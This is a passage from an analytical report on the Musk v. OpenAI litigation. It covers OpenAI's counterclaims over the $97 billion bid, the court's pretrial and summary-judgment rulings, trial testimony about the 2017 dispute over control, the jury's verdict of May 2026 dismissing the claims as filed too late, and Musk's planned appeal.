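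OpenAI alleges that the offer was a sham. According to the filing, the letter included no evidence of financing, and none of the investors had examined the business. OpenAI also says the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, though buyers could make such a joke and still intend to pay. It adds that Ron Baron, one of the investors, told CNBC he had committed only $5 million and suggested the aim was to get "discovery" and see "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The allegation about Baron is the most useful because it relies on a statement from Musk's side.

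The damage OpenAI alleges relates to its planned restructuring. It planned to exchange the nonprofit's interest in the for-profit business for shares in a new public benefit corporation, which might require valuing that interest first. A public bid of $97 billion could set a minimum for the valuation and make new investment more expensive. OpenAI also claims as damages what it spent on advisers and staff time to respond to the bid.

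The filing describes the bid as part of a longer campaign by Musk. He backed a six-month pause on advanced AI days after quietly incorporating xAI, and his personal lawyer then demanded OpenAI's internal records without disclosing the new company. He circulated an anonymous letter about Altman that OpenAI says was widely recognised as a hoax, dropped the state suit a day before the hearing, and urged investors to stay out of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture. OpenAI offers this history mainly to show that Musk would act similarly again, which it needs to show to get an injunction. It asked for an injunction, restitution, damages to be proved at trial, and punitive damages.

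OpenAI uses the control dispute to explain Musk's motive. In its account, he left because the others refused him control or a merger with Tesla. He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without dramatic change at "0%", adding "Not 1%". OpenAI says that when ChatGPT succeeded, he "could not abide it" and set out to damage the company. OpenAI also contrasts his donations with the $1 billion he pledged at the founding, when he promised to cover whatever others did not provide, but it did not sue him for the difference.

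Some of the filing's claims are carefully worded, such as the allegation that Musk wanted sole control "at least in the short term". But it presents the statement that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now" as Musk's own words, when they come from Brockman's text about a conversation. It also leaves out Altman's reassuring reply to Musk's email ending the talks, and goes straight to the Tesla proposal.

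OpenAI does not need to prove what Musk wanted in 2017 for either counterclaim. A grievance from that year may help explain his 2025 bid, but the filing contains a simpler explanation, that he owned a competitor by then.

Musk moved to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they targeted activity protected by the First Amendment, including his warnings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on 12 August 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). She also refused to apply the litigation privilege, which protects statements made as part of a lawsuit. According to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025), she considered Musk's publicity for the bid too far removed from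 advocacy in court. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the bid was a sham.

The judge had by then split the case into two phases and placed the counterclaims in the second. The jury heard only the first phase in May 2026, so its verdict did not decide the counterclaims. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on 26 May, about a week after the verdict, that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and getting ready for a potential second phase on his antitrust claims.

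### Splitting and narrowing Musk's case

Gonzalez Rogers split the case into phases on 4 April 2025. Each side had proposed a list of claims for the first phase, and she adopted OpenAI's. The claims about promises and donations would go first, and the antitrust claims would come later. The trial date moved from autumn 2025 to March 2026, according to Newsday, and later to the end of April.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued on 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract because emails exchanged over several years did not amount to one. She allowed Musk to argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract, a claim he dropped that October. She dismissed his false advertising claim partly because he had helped write the public statements of December 2015 that had supposedly misled him.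 She also dismissed the claims that he and Zilis brought on OpenAI's behalf.

The judge let the fraud claim proceed. OpenAI had argued that the founders' assurances were too vague to support it, but she found that Musk had identified statements that were specific enough. Four days later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after the restructuring. Musk's lawyers called the change "cosmetic".

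In July the judge struck 16 of OpenAI's 55 defences, complaining that both sides had "over-litigated" the case. According to Law360, the 16 included "unclean hands", the argument that a court should not help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. That defence would have been the most direct legal use for OpenAI's evidence that Musk had wanted the company for himself. She found the struck defences badly pleaded or irrelevant and did not decide what Musk had done. On 12 August, in the ruling that let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed, she dismissed Musk's revised racketeering claims (Swift, 2025, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*).

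### The summary judgment order of January 2026

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment on the four claims left against it in the first phase, and Gonzalez Rogers refused on 15 January 2026. A judge can grant summary judgment only if no important fact is in real dispute, and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the request.

In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge first rejected the argument that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving through intermediary funds. The funds had sent OpenAI money on his advice. She relied on a 2005 California case in which the court let a donor sue to enforce the terms of a gift. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, but the university did not hire anyone qualified.

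OpenAI argued that Musk had created no trust because he gave for its general purposes. Musk testified that he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source. Gonzalez Rogers held that a gift can create a trust even when its purpose matches what the charity already does, as with a gift to a research hospital for medical research. She left it for trial to determine whether Musk had attached those terms.

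The hospital comparison is imperfect because a gift for medical research limits how the hospital spends the money, while Musk's nonprofit term would limit what kind of organisation OpenAI could become. In this part of the order, the judge did not discuss whether Musk's own pursuit of a for-profit in 2017 counted against such a term.

On the question of a false promise, the judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. Her summary left out the condition in his sentence about lying, which made the notes sound worse than they are. OpenAI also objected that most of the donations came before the assurances of late 2017. She answered that the timing affected the damages and the filing deadline, but not whether the statements could be fraudulent.

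The order also cites an exchange from Microsoft's files. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft of plans for a "new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew, and doubted that they had funded an open effort in order to build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers used this exchange to send to trial a separate claim that Microsoft had knowingly assisted a breach of duty. The exchange is evidence of how OpenAI's purpose looked to an outsider at the time. It also shows that Altman was planning something commercial within about two months of Brockman's promise to try to remain a nonprofit, but it doesn't show what Altman had intended the previous September.

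Some of Musk's own deposition testimony helped OpenAI on the question of reliance. He said he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly gifts that year. But he also testified that he agreed to continue funding OpenAI once he understood that it would still be a nonprofit, open-source company, and he paid nearly $10 million more towards its office space after leaving the board. The judge reasoned that a person can have suspicions and still accept a reassurance. She left a jury to decide whether Musk had done so and whether that was reasonable. She also left the dispute over the filing deadline for trial.

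The rulings of March 2025 and January 2026 differed mostly because of the burden of proof. At the injunction stage, Musk had to persuade the judge that he would probably win. At summary judgment, OpenAI had to show that no reasonable jury could find for him. Evenly balanced evidence was therefore too weak for an injunction but enough for a trial, and the January order was not a prediction that Musk would win. The evidence had also grown, since Musk now had Brockman's notes and sworn testimony, but this helped the fraud claim much more than the trust claim. OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), continued to call the lawsuit "baseless".

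In the order's factual background, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk "insisted throughout those discussions that OpenAI remain a 'philanthropic endeavor'", which is awkward for OpenAI. She did not mention his demand for initial control, the majority stake or the company that Birchall registered, which are the core of OpenAI's account.

However, the only exhibit she cited for that sentence was the notes of the September 2017 call, from which Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively. One set of notes cannot show what he insisted on "throughout", and in the longer passage "philanthropic" did not mean "nonprofit". She added in a footnote that the parties might disagree about how the background facts were framed, so the sentence was not a finding against OpenAI, and it did not bind the jury.

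Musk then gave up part of what he had won by dropping his fraud claims. Gonzalez Rogers granted his request to "streamline" the case in this way on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Fortune (2026) reported. Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims went to trial. The jury would not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had made a fraudulent promise in 2017. Brockman's notes could still help Musk, but only as evidence of the donations' purpose and the defendants' credibility.

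## Testimony, the filing deadline and the 2026 verdict

Although Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, much of the testimony still concerned the founders' 2017 dispute. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and over the next three weeks the jury heard more than 20 witnesses, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Zilis. Musk sought up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring OpenAI had completed in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

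### The evidence rulings

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on four subjects that Musk wanted to keep from the jury: his relationship with Zilis, his politics, his trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017, and whether he had used ketamine. She excluded only the evidence about ketamine. She wrote that a memory lapse during the negotiations might have been relevant, but that the defendants had no other evidence that Musk used the drug or of how it would have affected him. She allowed the evidence about Burning Man because it bore on how much attention he was paying to the negotiations, which supposedly took place in the same period.

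The ruling on Zilis mattered more. Musk's own lawyer described the relationship as "at times a romantic relationship", and the judge called it "highly relevant" to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI. Much of what the founders told each other in September 2017 survives only in her messages, including Musk's insistence on a majority stake and some of the assurances he received. Her closeness to Musk gave the jury a reason to discount testimony that favoured him, but if anything it made the old messages that hurt him more believable.

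The judge also let OpenAI question Musk about xAI because his financial incentives were "directly at issue", but she would not allow a side trial on xAI's articles of incorporation. In Musk's favour, she excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general, neither of whom had objected to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated with the two offices but not how the negotiations ended.

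The court rejected the defendants' attempt to exclude an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Wazzan based the estimate partly on the stake proposed for Musk in the founders' 2017 capitalisation table. The win was awkward for Musk because his lawyers were presenting him as a donor who had wanted a charity, while his expert was relying on the share he would have held in a for-profit company.

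### What the founders said about control

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt put the control dispute first in his opening statement. "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," he told the jury, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt said Musk had wanted more than half of a for-profit company and had stopped his $5 million quarterly donations in the middle of the talks. He also said there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo answered that the case was about Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, not about Musk.

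Musk testified first, from 28 to 30 April, and presented himself as an advocate of AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that this clashed with OpenAI's argument that he had been content with a for-profit while he expected to control it. His testimony covered the 2017 plan for a for-profit subsidiary, in which the founders considered giving him a majority interest and what Bloomberg described as "virtually unequivocal control". But he said he broke with his co-founders because he had lost confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that by late 2022 he was worried that Altman was trying to "steal the charity" (PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

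The documents support part of this. Musk ended the talks by telling the others to either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, but only after they had objected to his control of the planned company. Any concern he had about preserving the nonprofit form had not stopped him from negotiating over its replacement.

Brockman gave the fullest account on the other side. On 4 May, Molo questioned him about a 2017 note in which he had asked what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). The exchange probably did Brockman some harm. He got far more than he had hoped for in 2017, but that is weak evidence of what he was planning when he and Altman reassured Musk.

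The next day, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, Brockman testified that Musk had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit company able to raise billions and compete with DeepMind. He said Musk had wanted a majority of the equity and "unilateral control", had proposed that Tesla absorb and fund OpenAI, and had wanted to pursue AGI at Tesla. The blog post *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) called him a calm and credible witness.

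Brockman also described a 2017 meeting at which he and Sutskever refused Musk the control he wanted. He said that Musk's mood changed and that Musk came around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman told the jury, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Musk instead picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made and stormed out. The emails are better evidence of Musk's terms than this testimony, which is about his temper.

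The emails mostly support Brockman's account. He and Sutskever had already used the word "unilateral" in their letter of 20 September 2017, so he did not invent it for the trial. Musk had asked for only "initial control", though his rules for adding directors could have let him keep it. The majority stake is a less convincing reason for the break, because Brockman and Sutskever had been willing to give him that but would not accept his power over the board.

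Altman's testimony matched Brockman's on the central point, that Musk had been seeking more control (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). He also accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sutskever was a difficult witness for both sides. In 2017 he had co-written the objection to Musk's control, but he told the jury that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in 2023 (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). That testimony supported Molo's argument that Altman was a habitual liar, but not Musk's version of the 2017 talks.

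By the end, both camps were alleging that "it's the other guy who was trying to control it", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* put it. The jurors never had to decide which side was right, because the first questions on their form were about dates.

### Counting back from August 2024

Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* gives the statutes of limitations, or deadlines for bringing legal claims, from the judge's jury instructions. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the cutoff dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. A claim was too late if he knew or should have known before its cutoff that he had it. The remaining claim, that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, also had a three-year limit. Its cutoff was 14 November 2021, because Musk did not sue Microsoft until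 14 November 2024.

The two-year limit resulted partly from Musk's concession at the January hearing that his unjust enrichment claim rested on an implied agreement and not on fraud. Gonzalez Rogers therefore applied the shorter period for unwritten contracts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. On timeliness, she ruled only on the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. OpenAI had not challenged the trust claim as untimely, and the jury was the first to consider whether it was.

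Musk made his last payment to OpenAI, for its office space, on 14 September 2020. If the filing period had started with the donations, both claims would have been late. He therefore needed the discovery rule, which postpones the start of the period until the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to.

OpenAI had proposed two dates by which Musk had such reason. The first was 2017, when, according to his deposition, he began to suspect that he was being "swindled" and that Altman and Brockman really wanted a closed company run for maximum profit. The judge had not treated this suspicion as decisive, and the date fits poorly with the claims that reached trial, because OpenAI had no for-profit company in 2017 and a donor who suspects that a charity will misuse his money cannot yet sue over the misuse. The suspicion was more damaging to the fraud claim, which Musk had dropped.

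The evidence for the second date was stronger. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the planned for-profit subsidiary, on 31 August 2018, and a draft of the public announcement explaining the "capped-profit" company on 6 March 2019. Musk did not respond to either. On 11 March, the day of the announcement, he asked to be described as having no financial interest. Microsoft's first investment became public that July. The judge also noted that people close to Musk had received information about OpenAI's plans, as he had hoped when he told Zilis in 2018 to stay friendly with the company.

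At trial, Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen repeatedly brought up September 2020. That month, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The table shows when each deadline would have passed if the clock had started at these events. Musk sued on 5 August 2024.

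| Possible start of the clock | Charitable trust (three years) | Unjust enrichment (two years) |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's suspicions, 2017 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Term sheet, 31 August 2018 | 31 August 2021 | 31 August 2020 |
| OpenAI LP announced, 11 March 2019 | 11 March 2022 | 11 March 2021 |
| "Captured by Microsoft", September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2022 |
| Fear of a stolen charity, late 2022 | late 2025 | late 2024 |
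| Microsoft's $10 billion deal, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2025 |

Musk's claims were therefore on time only if he had no reason to sue over the trust before August 2021 or over unjust enrichment before August 2022.

Musk answered in January that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. Some of the evidence supported him. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their profits was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that cap was reached. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap. Musk said he did not learn the true extent of the changes until 2023, when OpenAI announced the $10 billion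 deal with Microsoft.

At trial Musk relied on a somewhat different argument. He said the 2019 and 2021 Microsoft deals had not alerted him to a claim because he saw nothing wrong with them. On his account, the defendants "stole the charity" with the third deal, which Molo called a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. This would explain why Musk ignored the term sheet and the draft announcement, since on this view they contained nothing to complain about. But it is hard to reconcile with his September 2020 post that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, which shows he had at least noticed a problem with Microsoft's role by then.

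The control dispute weakened Musk's argument that he had met the filing deadline. In 2017 he had negotiated the shares and board seats of a for-profit OpenAI, so he was better placed than most donors to understand a term sheet for one. The more his lawyers emphasized Brockman's notes and the suspicions of that year, the more reason he seemed to have had to look closely at what Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI had its own difficulty in arguing that Musk should have known about his claims while denying that he had any.

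Accounts differ on when Musk says he found out. FindLaw gives 2022, his testimony about the charity being stolen points to late that year, and his lawyers had told the court 2023. Each date can fall within both limits, although late 2022 is only a few months inside the second. Musk wanted to show the jury posts that a former OpenAI executive had written in May 2024, as a sign that he could not have discovered the change sooner. Gonzalez Rogers excluded them because Musk had, by his own account, reached his conclusion and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

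In January the judge had declined to decide when Musk had notice of the alleged fraud. The factfinder at trial normally decides that question, and a defendant who wants to win on it earlier has "an extremely difficult burden". The judge thought a reasonable jury could accept either account of what Musk knew.

### The verdict of 18 May

The jury deliberated for less than two hours on Monday 18 May. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public (2026)). Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow it, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims from the bench. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the claims "are dismissed as untimely".

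The verdict form had eight questions, and the jurors answered two of them, as MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported. Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, goes through the form. Question 1 asked whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim, and Question 3 asked the same about unjust enrichment. The jurors ticked "yes" both times, and the form then told them to skip everything else. They gave no answer on:

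- whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman, Brockman or OpenAI had breached it
- whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves
- whether Microsoft had aided a breach
- laches, the defence that a plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant
- unclean hands, OpenAI's defence based on Musk's own conduct

The last of these, unclean hands, was the closest the jury could have come to judging Musk's part in the control dispute. Gonzalez Rogers had struck OpenAI's unclean-hands defence in July 2025, but a defence of that name was on the verdict form by the time of the trial. The jury was not asked who had wanted control in 2017, or whether Altman and Brockman had meant what they told Musk that autumn.

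Some reports made the verdict sound broader than it was. MLex wrote that the jury had found no breach of Musk's charitable trust, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* wrote that the jury had found the defendants "not liable" for one. The defendants owe Musk nothing on these claims, but the jury did not find that they had honored a charitable trust. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded that Musk was aware of the change before 2021, but the verdict form did not record that either. The jurors could answer "yes" if he should have known, even if he did not. They also did not have to pick a date, so one juror may have been thinking of the 2019 announcement and another of the 2020 post.

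But the jurors must have rejected the argument that Musk had no reason to sue until the 2023 deal. The evidence of his silence in 2018 and 2019 and his complaint in 2020 is enough to explain why, whatever they thought of Brockman's notes.

### The appeal

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal on the day of the verdict. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", and said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026)). He was right about the merits, but "technicality" understates the finding, since the jury heard three weeks of evidence that included what he knew and when.

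Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (DW). Appeals courts consider questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when those are clearly wrong. The judge and nine jurors had agreed on this finding. Musk would probably do better with a legal argument, such as that the 2023 deal was a new breach with its own deadline, than by asking the court to reweigh his emails.

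Swift reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, but no ruling on one was publicly known as of early December 2026, and the dismissal remained the outcome of the trial. The next trial between the two sides is in a separate case, in which X Corp and SpaceXAI, two of Musk's companies, accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear it in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Apple settled with Musk's companies in September.
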